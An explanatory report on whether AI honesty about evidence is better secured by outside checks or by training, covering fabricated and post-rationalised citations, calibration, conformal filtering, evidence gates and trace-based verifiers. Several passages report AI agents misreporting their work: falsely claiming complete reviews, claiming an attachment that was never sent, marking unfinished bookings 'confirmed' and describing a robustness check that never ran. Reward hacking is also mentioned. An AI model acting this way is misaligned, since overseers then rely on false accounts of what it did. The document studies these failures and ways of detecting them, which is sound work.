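# AI honesty about evidence: external checks or training

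## What honesty about evidence requires

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that produce text a fragment at a time, following patterns from very large collections of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, as do AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps by using tools to search the web, open files and run code. People now use these systems to write reports that make claims about evidence, such as that a study found a certain result, that a source supports a sentence, or that the system ran a certain test. Some of these claims misrepresent the evidence. One remedy is to check claims from outside the model and block or flag those that fail. The other is to train the model to claim only what its evidence supports, with the right degree of confidence.

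Most systems that cite sources use retrieval grounding. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A search component fetches documents that probably contain the answer, and the system gives them to the model with the user's question. The model then writes an answer with citations that link to the sources. A "deep research" agent searches and reasons over several rounds before it writes. The procedure's weakness is that nothing in it forces the model to answer from the fetched documents rather than from knowledge it acquired in training.

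Suppose a hospital asks such an agent to review a drug against relapse, and the agent writes, "in a trial of 240 patients, relapse fell by 30% [3]". To check this sentence, a reader would first split it into atomic claims. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) defines an atomic claim as the smallest piece of text that a reader can check independently, such as a number or a conclusion. The sentence contains at least three: the trial had 240 patients, relapse fell by 30%, and source 3 reports both.

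### Six ways to misstate the evidence

A model can produce a plausible author, title and journal for a paper that nobody wrote, and such references have reached both the scientific literature and court filings. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone. A Lancet study summarised in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, and in one in 277 in early 2026. Agents that search databases can do much better. In *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), agents worked on unsolved biomedical questions, and only 0.7% of their 4,863 citations failed to lead to a real record.

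But many of those real records did not support the claim. Jeong puts the share at 15.9%, or 10.6% with a judge model from a different family; medical experts have not yet checked either figure. One agent wrote that a vaccine was about 91% effective, which was roughly right, but linked to an eye study that did not mention vaccines. In the drug review, source 3 might be a trial of another drug, or it might contain the 30% figure, but for a subgroup of 60 patients. A program that only searched source 3 for "30%" would miss the second error. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) uses "misattribution" for real numbers that belong to a different experiment, metric or run.

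A citation can also misrepresent where a claim came from, even when the source supports it. The agent may have picked up the 30% during training, written the sentence from memory, and then attached source 3 because its wording matched. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. They count a citation as faithful only if the system retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally influenced it. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations did not meet this definition.

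Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control, on a small open model. They copied four words from the model's answer into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, left the genuine source in place, and ran the model again. The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% on web-based questions. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker. After the change, it cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The test detects only citations that follow matching words, so it may miss other kinds of post-rationalisation.

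Omission is harder to see, because every individual claim in the report can be correct. Suppose the agent also retrieved a trial of 600 patients in which the drug made no difference, and left it out. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) contains a similar constructed case, about the effect of stimulating surroundings on brain inflammation in mice. The altered text omits the two most relevant findings and goes straight to the remaining uncertainty, yet still reads plausibly. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues measured a cruder form of omission in 2025. On debate questions, 54.7% of answers from GPT-5's deep research mode and 94.8% of those from Copilot's equivalent lacked statements on one of the two sides. Automated judges also have trouble detecting omissions. In tests on AI-written clinical notes, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that rewording the instructions did not make judges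 usable for spotting missing facts, but breaking the question into checks on particular facts did help.

An agent can report the correct numbers and still express more confidence than they support. Suppose 40 of 120 patients relapsed on a placebo and 28 of 120 on a drug. Relapse was 30% lower on the drug, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 54% to a rise of 6%, so the trial alone leaves open whether the drug works. An agent that goes from "relapse fell by 30% in this trial" to "the drug cuts relapse by 30%" has overstated its evidence.

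The agent may also misreport its own work. It might add that it recalculated the 30% from the patient data when its execution trace (the log of its actions and of what its tools returned) contains no such calculation. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files, and compared the final reports with the traces. In 67.9% of runs, the agent had not looked at every file, even though reading a single line counted as looking at a file. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read from every file.

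Overstatement seems to be the typical error when AI agents report evidence. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it classified overstated how far the task had succeeded. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research report that included a "robustness check" on 44 catalogued passages, though the agent's code contained no trace of it. An LLM judge gave the report full marks without comparing it with the code.

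### Truth, support and honesty

A claim is true if it matches the world. A source supports a claim if a fair reading of the source gives good reason to accept the claim. An assertion is honest about evidence if it matches what the system has grounds to say. Any one of these can hold while the other two fail, as three versions of the drug review show.

| What happened | True | Supported by source 3 | Honest |
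|---|---|---|---|
| A trial of 240 patients did find a 30% fall, but the agent guessed the figure and cited an eye study it had not opened | Yes | No | No |
| Source 3 prints 30% by mistake for 13%, and the agent had already read the published correction | No | Yes | No |
| Source 3 prints 13%, but a faulty tool for reading PDFs gave the agent 30% | No | No | Yes |

Even researchers confuse whether a claim is true with whether the evidence supports it. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish the two in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. A reference text supports a claim if it gives sufficient evidence for the claim. A text can fail to support a claim without contradicting it, since it may contain nothing on the point. A test of support rejects an answer if the text doesn't support every claim in it. A test of factual correctness rejects the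 answer only if a claim in it contradicts the text or is specific and false.

If the reference gives only the 30% and the agent correctly adds that the trial lasted a year, the answer is correct but not fully supported by the reference. Valjakka and colleagues compared automated graders with human labels for correctness on 900 answers. Most LLM judges agreed better with the humans when told to grade correctness instead of support. But support is often the right test for a sentence with a citation, because citing a source implies that it backs the sentence.

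*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines honesty in terms of belief. A model lies if it states something other than what it believes and intends the listener to accept it. The benchmark treats the answer a model gives consistently under neutral questioning as its belief, then tests whether pressure changes that answer. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60).

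A standard based on belief excuses a system that believes something on no evidence. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) lists some other rules that philosophers have proposed for assertion: assert only what is true, assert only what you have warrant for, and assert only what you know. Under the rule in *Assertion and Belief* (2026), it must be reasonable for the speaker to believe the claim, and the assertion must rest at least partly on whatever makes that belief reasonable. An agent that guessed the 30% and later found a paper to match would meet only the first requirement.

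A practical argument also supports judging honesty by a model's grounds for its claims. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that researchers often cannot tell what, if anything, a model takes to be true, and that honesty then cannot be workably defined in terms of belief. Retrieved documents and tool outputs leave records that an outsider can compare with what the model reports. Knowledge from training leaves no such record, so the argument is much stronger for cited claims and reports of work than for what a model writes from memory.

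### Calibration

When a system states how sure it is, the natural test is calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often its claims are right. About 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes this in one number, which is 0 for perfect calibration. To calculate it, researchers group the answers into bands by stated confidence, find the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers.

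*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports how models answered financial questions from a folder that mixed the relevant documents with many irrelevant ones. The bands for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were as follows.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Mean confidence | Correct | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–59% | 6 | 42.5% | 16.7% | 25.8 |
| 60–79% | 5 | 72.0% | 100% | 28.0 |
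| 80–89% | 26 | 85.4% | 65.4% | 20.0 |
| 90–100% | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% | 4.6 |

The weighted average is (6 × 25.8 + 5 × 28.0 + 26 × 20.0 + 81 × 4.6) / 118, or about 10 points, an ECE of 0.10. The same calculation for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gives 0.19. That model put nearly all its answers in the top band, with a mean confidence of 98%, and got about 81% of them right. Both figures are rough. Two of Fable's bands hold only a few answers, and Sánchez found on review that the grading program had rejected some correct answers because of their format.

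*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out another limitation of ECE. An agent that is right in 70% of its claims and states 70% confidence in every one has an ECE of zero, but its confidence scores don't help the hospital tell which claims to doubt. The Brier score is more sensitive to this problem. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a correct claim counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For a claim stated at 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 if the claim is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

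A model can rank problems well by how likely it is to solve them and still be poorly calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates were far too high, but they tended to be higher for the conjectures it went on to settle. Accuracy doesn't guarantee calibration either. The most accurate of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) was not the best calibrated.

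### The two remedies

An external check is any test of a model's assertions by a program, a person or another model. A citation verifier tests whether a cited source exists and supports the sentence that cites it. A claim checker judges whether a body of evidence supports an atomic claim. An evidence gate goes further and blocks a claim until the agent links it to recorded evidence of the required kind. For the claim "I recalculated the 30%", that evidence could be a logged calculation with its result.

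Training changes the model so that it does not write the unsupported sentence, or writes it with a suitable hedge. Much of this work uses reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers, a scoring procedure gives each a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with high rewards more likely. For chatbots, the reward often comes from a second model that imitates human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a version in which a program gives a fixed reward to verifiably correct answers and 0 to all others.

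What the model learns depends on what the reward covers. A program can grade an answer to "how many patients were in the trial?" by comparing it with 240, but this doesn't check the citation. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other groups had trained with RLVR from the same base model. All three attached unfaithful citations at about the base model's rate or slightly above it, and the test was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. Such a reward also gives 0 to both a wrong guess and an honest "I don't know", so guessing earns more on average. The more general danger is reward hacking, in which the model raises its measured reward without getting better at what the designers wanted to measure.

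Owain Evans and colleagues proposed both remedies in *Truthful AI* (2021). They argued that society could hold AI systems to more precise standards of truthfulness than it applies to people. Outside institutions would certify systems and rule on alleged falsehoods, and developers would train the systems to be truthful. Evans and colleagues also saw a risk in rewarding honesty alone, because a system that must say what it believes might come to hold convenient false beliefs.

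The choice between checking and training depends partly on three practical questions. The first is whether a model can circumvent either approach, by finding wording that satisfies a checker or behaviour that earns the reward while its evidence remains as weak as before. The second is how well each approach carries over to new settings. A verifier built for medical journals may fail on company accounts, and habits from training on mathematics may not appear in a drug review. The third is how much work remains for the overseer, the person or organisation that must decide whether to rely on the output. In the example, the overseer is the hospital, which has to decide whether to prescribe the drug.

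## The case for checking assertions from outside the model

A hospital can compare an AI agent's statement that "relapse fell by 30%" with the cited trial and the log of what the agent did. The argument for external checks is that this comparison can be enough to judge the claim, even though the hospital cannot see why the agent wrote it.

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) applies this argument to official statistics. Models sometimes copy a figure wrongly even after retrieving the right one, so the paper has the software that displays the answer decide which numbers count as verified. The model must tag each number with the identifier of a record in a trusted database. The display software looks up the record, compares the two values and adds a mark if they agree. A number gets no mark if its identifier is missing, matches no record or leads to a different value. The model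 can't produce a mark by writing "verified" beside a number, because the software ignores that text.

Such a check does not depend on trusting the model, because even a careless, badly trained or deceptive model passes only if its number matches the record. After training, a developer may show that a model was honest in nearly every test, but the hospital has to decide whether to accept the next answer, and the check examines that answer.

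A check can also record the claim, the evidence and the rule used to compare them, so that an auditor who trusts neither the hospital nor the developer can repeat the comparison. A trained model's parameters contain no comparable record of why it made a particular claim.

The owner of a check can correct it without retraining anything. Solatorio keeps the matching rules in a separate policy. For example, the official figure for economic growth in the Philippines in 2024 was 5.7%. An answer of 6% passes if the policy allows rounding to a whole number, and fails if it requires one decimal place. For drug doses, the policy could require exact equality. A hospital can change such a rule itself, but it usually needs the developer to retrain a commercial model. It can also apply the same rule to every model it uses to compare suppliers.

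These advantages apply only to what is checked. Solatorio's mark covers a single number, and he warns that readers may take it as a guarantee of the whole answer. A drug review is mostly sentences rather than numbers from a database, and checking sentences takes more steps.

### The fact-checking pipeline

Most of these steps come from automated fact-checking, which researchers developed largely for claims made by people. The FEVER benchmark (Thorne and colleagues, 2018) tested how well systems could check short claims against Wikipedia. FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) split biographies written by language models into single-fact claims and measured how many of them a knowledge source supported. ALCE (Gao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the citations in a model's answer were correct and complete.

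*OpenFC* (2026) describes the usual steps in checking a claim: analyse it, retrieve evidence, assess the evidence and reach a verdict. A system that controls an AI's output must then act on the verdict.

Some sentences in a report contain nothing to check, and people disagree about which ones. For *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) had three annotators mark which of 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers contained factual claims. The annotators' agreement was 0.44 in their first practice round and 0.72 in the final one, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

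Metropolitansky and Larson's own system, Claimify, uses an LLM to drop sentences that contain nothing verifiable and to trim opinions from the rest. It then looks for sentences with more than one meaning. For example, a sentence about AI bringing advances in clean energy and farming at two companies could mean that both fields advanced at both companies, or one at each. If the context doesn't show which is meant, Claimify extracts no claim from the sentence. This avoids checking something the writer didn't mean, but it also leaves vague sentences unchecked, so a cautious evidence gate would have to treat them as unverified.

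Long reports are also harder to check because the evidence for a claim may appear several pages earlier. The pipeline in *DEER* (2025) traces such claims back to that evidence. With this step, it covers about 91% of the verifiable claims.

A checker that splits a sentence into separate claims can report which one fails. In the drug review, source 3 might support the figure of 240 patients but not the 30%. But a claim can lose the context that gave it its meaning. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith supported government regulation. The fragment "John Smith supports government regulations" could fail the check because Smith opposes regulation of AI, even though the original sentence was correct.

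To test whether the missing context matters, they write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, retrieve evidence for each version, and see whether the verdict changes. They also reject the idea that smaller claims are always better. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two obvious claims, but one could keep dividing it down to "California exists".

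The evidence on splitting text into separate claims before checking it is mixed. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, found mostly minor faults in 11 of 120 passages after splitting. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helps when the checker has evidence matched to each part and reliable verdicts on the parts, but can make no difference or do harm otherwise. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no published criterion that guarantees splitting preserves truth. How well a splitting method works also depends on the kind of text. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) replaced FActScore's splitting instructions because, outside biographies, they often produced claims that no external source could settle.

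**Retrieving evidence.** A checker can fetch the source if a sentence cites one, but otherwise it has to search. When *Stick to What You Know* checks biographies, it finds the five most relevant Wikipedia pages for each claim and selects five passages as evidence. A checker that looks only for supporting passages may miss a better study that disagrees. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) therefore gives a fact-checking agent written guidance based on the methods of professional fact-checkers. The agent ranks sources in four tiers by reliability, considers whether they are independent of each other, and must search for counter-evidence before it reaches a verdict. In the drug review, that search might find the 600-patient trial that the review left out.

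The checker must then decide whether the evidence supports the claim. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) uses a standard from argumentation theory, under which evidence must license a claim, not merely appear alongside it. A source that gives the 30% figure only for a subgroup of 60 patients would fail this test.

Some systems make this judgement with a small entailment model, trained to decide whether one text follows from another, while others use an LLM. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) compared 12 LLMs and one specialised checker, and found that the most advanced LLMs did best when the instructions included a few worked examples. It also found that wrong or ambiguous labels in the test data could change the ranking considerably, so small differences between checkers deserve little weight.

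Small models can still check assertions well enough. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, checked biographies against Wikipedia pages and found that a small entailment model matched or beat LLM scorers while using less than a hundredth of the computation. Those scorers were small and medium-sized open models, so the result does not contradict *Verifying the Verifiers*. Checkers that need little computation also appeal to developers who use the results as training rewards.

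When a claim fails a check, the system can block it, return it to the model for repair, or show it with a warning. Blocking protects the reader from false claims but also removes true ones that the checker failed to confirm. A warning keeps those true claims but leaves the reader to investigate. Repair gives the model a chance to find better evidence or weaken the claim, but it requires another round of writing and checking.

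### Filtering claims to a target error rate

When a checker produces a score rather than a yes or no, somebody has to choose a cut-off. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, show how to set it so that a chosen share of answers contain no false claims. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a cut-off from past cases.

Suppose the hospital wants at least 80% of the agent's answers to be free of false claims. It takes 50 past answers, splits them into claims and has people label each claim as correct or incorrect. The checker scores each claim. For each answer, the hospital finds the lowest cut-off score that leaves only correct claims when every claim below it is deleted. It sorts the 50 cut-offs from lowest to highest and adopts the 41st. From then on, the system deletes every claim that scores below it.

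The 41st cut-off comes from a general formula. With n labelled answers and a tolerated error rate α, the rule takes the cut-off at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 51 × 0.8 = 40.8, which rounds up to 41. The proof assumes that the new answer and the 50 old ones are exchangeable, which means roughly that the new one is like another draw from the same pile. The new answer's lowest safe cut-off is then equally likely to fall in any of 51 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls no higher than the 41st cut-off is 41/51, or just over 80%.

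The guarantee applies to whole answers, since one remaining false claim makes an answer count as wrong. But it is an average over many answers and many possible sets of labelled examples, so the share of correct answers could be below 80% for questions about a particular disease, or with the 50 examples the hospital labelled. In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments, the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across sets of examples.

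The guarantee also doesn't ensure a useful answer, because an empty one contains no false claims. On biographies by GPT-4, filtering raised the share of fully correct answers from less than a third to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On a set of mathematics problems, it raised the share by about 15 points and removed only about 10% of the claims. The difference depends largely on how well the scores separate correct claims from incorrect ones. Mohri and Hashimoto's best scoring method generated five more answers to the same question and counted how many repeated the claim, without consulting any sources. But filtering works with any score, including one from a claim checker that reads the evidence.

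Chen and colleagues tested cases where the assumption of exchangeability fails. They set cut-offs using claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to claims from smaller open models. The share of correct answers could then fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some correct claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the labelled examples brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty. A hospital that changed its model would therefore need to label new examples before relying on the same guarantee.

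The basic method also judges each claim separately. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that this suits a biography better than an argument, because a filter may delete a step that a later one depends on. Later methods map these dependencies and keep connected steps together, but the map must be correct.

### Rules that a program can apply

If the evidence is structured data, a checker can avoid scores altogether. *SoK* describes VeriFin, a system that compares financial claims with filed accounts and passes the arithmetic to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison systems accepted between 6 and 92. *SoK* also notes that such methods are limited because a claim can be logically sound and still mislead readers, because they infer more from it than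 it states.

In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) tested an evidence gate of this kind on explanations of credit card recommendations. An optimisation program picks one to three cards to suit a customer's spending, and an LLM explains the choice. For each claim, the LLM must list the records, names and numbers that the claim relies on. Each claim must pass four gates, which compare these lists with the program's output.

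Gupta illustrates the gates with two claims, simplified from ones that models produced. The first, that the card us-bank-altitude-go earns $1031.00 with no credits and no fee, is meant to justify the card's fee. The second, "citi-strata-elite wins DINING (delta $691.60 over amex-gold)", compares two cards.

| Gate | Requirement | Fee claim | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Evidence | Every cited record exists | Passes | Passes |
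| 2. Names | Every listed name appears in the program's output | Passes | Fails: amex-gold does not appear |
| 3. Numbers | Every listed number exactly matches one in the output | Passes | Passes |
| 4. Type | The claim cites the type of record that its kind requires | Passes: cites a fee calculation | Passes: cites a record of the best card in each category |

The reader sees the first claim. The system returns the second to the model with an error message naming amex-gold. The model has one chance to repair its claims, and the system then deletes any that still fail. The check uses no LLM, so the same claim and data always produce the same result. The system also computes a digital fingerprint of the data, which lets an auditor confirm that a repeated check used the same evidence. Checking a typical explanation with 14 claims takes about nine millionths of a second.

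Gupta tested three models on 50 spending profiles and three customer goals. For each combination of profile and goal, each model wrote one explanation with the full evidence and another with only a short summary. This produced 900 explanations without repair, and another 900 included one round of repair. The results with the full evidence were as follows:

| Model | Claims rejected before repair | Claims rejected after repair | Verified claims per explanation, before and after |
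|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.3% | 72.0% | 1.60, then 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.9% | 58.7% | 4.29, then 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.9% | 45.7% | 7.15, then 6.67 |

Repair helped less than the falling rejection rates suggest. Llama and Sonnet ended up with fewer verified claims than before because they dropped claims when asked to correct them. GPT-4o-mini gained 0.14 verified claims per explanation, an increase too small to rule out chance. A second round of repair made no clear difference for Sonnet. Even after repair, blocking left about a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's explanations with no verified claims to show.

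The rejection rates don't measure how many claims were false. Nearly all of Sonnet's rejected claims failed the fourth gate, and Sonnet made no number errors before repair. The models had not been told in the instructions which type of record each kind of claim required, so they learned this only from the error messages. In a smaller rerun, 138 of the 139 claims that failed the fourth gate cited a record of the wrong type, and such claims may well be true. The rule is not arbitrary, though. When Gupta showed 25 of these rejected claims to three people, most of them agreed in 22 cases that the cited records were unsuitable.

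The other gates also made mistakes in both directions. Gupta had three people judge 25 claims by the standards of the first three gates. On four claims, all three people accepted numbers that the program had rejected, mainly because it treated 2400.0 and 2400.00 as different. Errors like this in an outside check can be fixed quickly and without any training. Here, the program can compare the values instead of the characters, as Solatorio's does.

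A more serious mistake occurred on a claim that mentioned "general purchases", a phrase missing from the allowed names. The model had left its lists empty, so the gates found nothing wrong and the claim passed. VERITYGATE checks what the model declares, not the sentence itself, so it still relies partly on the model. Solatorio's design also relies on the model to label its numbers, but it treats an unlabelled number as unverified, so the number doesn't get a verification mark. The strict version of the argument for external checks requires a design like Solatorio's, in which missing information always counts against the claim.

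### Checking an agent's account of its work

When an agent reports what it did, the evidence is in its execution trace and in the final state, meaning the files and data that exist when it stops. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to send a new employee a welcome email with the staff handbook attached. The email said the handbook was attached, but the agent's call to the email tool contained no attachment. A judge that saw the tool calls as well as the email noticed the error, which a judge that read only the email would have had no reason to suspect.

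The final state can mislead as well. In the same evaluation, another agent declared a flight booking complete without looking at the page that would have shown its status. The booking was incomplete, but the agent added two flights to the user's calendar and marked them "confirmed". To anyone who checked only the calendar, the entries would have seemed to support the agent's claim.

A checker therefore needs a record that the agent cannot rewrite. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the agent's tools creates a signed receipt for every call. The receipt lists the tool, the time, the number of results and digital fingerprints of the input and output. If the agent reports five search results and the receipt shows three, a program detects the difference. A missing receipt shows that a search the agent described did not happen.

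Receipts establish what a tool returned, but not whether the result supports the agent's conclusion. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) reports these two matters separately and warns that the logs can retain sensitive material. A hospital that kept full receipts of searches in patient records would have to restrict access to the receipts and limit how long it stored them.

#### Sauron

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) combines receipts with judgements about meaning. Its system, Sauron, checks whether an agent's work meets each criterion on a list. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replies only that it has updated the report. The trace contains 51 events, and the list has 30 criteria. One is that the Amazon total in the saved report must match the account data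 the agent retrieved.

An LLM called the investigator searches the trace and the final state. Each query returns only a limited amount of text, so the investigator never has to read the whole record at once. It finds an Amazon total of $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the account data.

The investigator cannot use these findings until another component has confirmed them. It submits each one as an evidence atom, made up of a claim, a type of evidence and a locator. The locator gives the exact place to look, such as a file path or the number of an event in the trace. The other component fetches the content there. If the claim is exact, such as "the stored savings goal is $20,000", a program can compare the values. If the claim needs interpretation, it goes to a separate model call that is given only the claim and the fetched content. Sanayei and colleagues isolate this checker so that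 the investigator's earlier reasoning doesn't influence it.

If Sauron cannot retrieve the cited evidence, it rejects the atom and returns the reason to the investigator. In the example, it rejects a claim that the agent emailed the report. The investigator then proposes a verdict, and Sauron accepts it only if confirmed atoms support it. The two Amazon totals differ, so the agent has not met the criterion. A receipt lists the atoms that support the verdict. If the investigator runs out of time or computation, Sauron marks the remaining criteria as unmet and notes that evidence was missing.

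Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 recorded runs of a personal-assistant agent. Human annotators had labelled all 2,586 criteria, and about 30% were unmet. The main measure was F1, which combines the share of criteria marked unmet that really were unmet with the share of unmet criteria that the checker found. A perfect checker scores 1. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron scored 0.96. The best rival, Gandalf, which inspects the final state but not the trace, scored 0.92 and cost more. Sauron also had the highest F1 with each of the seven other models tested.

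A second test used recorded runs with planted faults, such as a removed tool call or an added claim about an action that the agent had never taken. Each of the 637 faulty records had a matching clean one. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean records.

Autorubric, a judge that used the same model as Sauron but saw only the user's request and the agent's response, scored an F1 of 0.65 on the human-labelled criteria. It caught 51% of the planted faults and raised false alarms on 68% of the clean records. When Sanayei and colleagues gave it the full trace, it caught 84% of the faults, with 13% false alarms. Access to evidence therefore accounts for most of the difference between the two systems. Other experiments support this. Sauron's F1 fell by 0.15 when it could not see the trace, and by 0.03 when it stopped confirming the investigator's claims.

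Gupta also had GPT-4o judge, without access to the evidence, which of two credit card explanations was more useful. On average, it preferred explanations by models that had seen only a summary over explanations made up of verified claims. But it chose whichever explanation came first in 83% of its judgements, so this preference may mean little.

Sauron's results on planted faults probably overstate its accuracy. On 117 recorded runs with real errors from a benchmark called TRAIL, it found 73% of the annotated error locations and identified both the location and the type of error in 44% of cases. The best rivals scored 55% and 25%. All the runs in the first two tests came from one agent doing one kind of work, and nobody had trained that agent to deceive Sauron.

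Sanayei and colleagues also reviewed all 65 criteria on which Sauron and the human labels disagreed. In 62 of them, the dispute was about how to read the criterion rather than what the evidence showed. In 48, Sauron had read the criterion more strictly than the annotators. Settling such cases takes clearer criteria or a decision about how strict the check should be, not better evidence.

#### Agent-as-a-Verifier

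A checker can also run new tests instead of relying on what the agent recorded. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses several LLMs with separate roles. One turns the agent's account into a set of linked claims. Another uses only the task and the initial setup to work out what a successful result would require, so that the agent's account cannot lower the standard. Others propose tests, run them and review the results. An ordinary program then combines the results into a verdict and saves the evidence in a certificate. If an essential test cannot run, the certificate does not mark the result as fully verified.

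Sun and colleagues applied the system to recorded attempts at computing tasks. For 36 tasks, the five available attempts included both successes and failures. The system ranked a successful attempt first, or tied for first, on 30 of them. A method that used the same model to score the written record did so on 24, and the best published version of that method on about 28. Unlike a score, the certificates also give reasons. The benchmark had given one attempt full marks for a fast program for finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the program's answer failed the condition stated in the task. Anyone can check this by running the program on that matrix.

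The system also helped agents that received its objections while they worked. One agent solved 63 of 87 computing tasks without the verifier and 73 with it, though the work then took about ten times as long.

The verifier's errors show how far one can improve a check without changing the agent. In one task, the agent had to rank documents by similarity to a query and report the fifth, but it reported the wrong one. The verifier, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, accepted the agent's own ranking as evidence and certified the result. Sun and colleagues then replaced Luna with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and changed nothing else. This time the verifier confirmed only what the agent had recorded and delivered, and withheld full verification. But both models wrongly certified an attempt to recover a damaged database, because they judged its contents against the version that the agent itself had repaired.

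## The case for training the model to be honest

External checks cannot settle every sentence in a drug review. If the agent writes that "the effect is probably smaller in older patients", no database would show whether "probably" is the right word. The case for training is that an honest model would choose words that express only as much confidence as it had grounds for.

Training also changes the model's parameters, so its effects are present wherever people use the model, without a separate checking system. A hospital has to build or buy an evidence gate for each kind of document, and a patient who asks the same model a medical question on a phone has no gate at all. Training also affects what the model writes in the first place, while a gate blocks claims after they are written. Blocking can leave the reader with no verified claims, as it sometimes did in Gupta's tests, when a better-trained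 model might have written claims worth showing.

A model may also have information that an outside checker lacks, since the checker sees only the finished text and perhaps a log. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which a model's internal activity, and its answers about its own certainty, helped predict whether its statements were right. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites experiments that link models' reports about themselves to their internal states. An agent may therefore be the best source on whether it guessed a figure or skipped half the files.

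Calibrated confidence also partly answers the objection that good average behaviour doesn't tell the hospital whether to accept the next answer. If the agent gives one claim 95% confidence and another 60%, the hospital can rely on the first and look up the second. But this works only if the percentages are accurate for the kind of question the hospital asks, and developers can score confidence only on questions whose answers they know. For other questions, the argument depends on the calibration learned in training still holding.

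### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

Developers build an LLM in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, often with reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces plausible falsehoods, and that these falsehoods survive post-training because of how the field grades models.

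Researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never seen. But it has learned that questions about birthdays are answered with dates, so it produces one.

This would happen even if every sentence in the training text were true. To prove it, Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a classifier that sorts statements into valid and false. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. They then consider a test set in which half the statements are valid and half are random falsehoods. If the classifier gets a share m of this set wrong, the share of falsehoods in what the model generates is at least

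2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that pretraining tends to keep small. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small too. The model therefore generates falsehoods at a rate of at least about 2m. A related result implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

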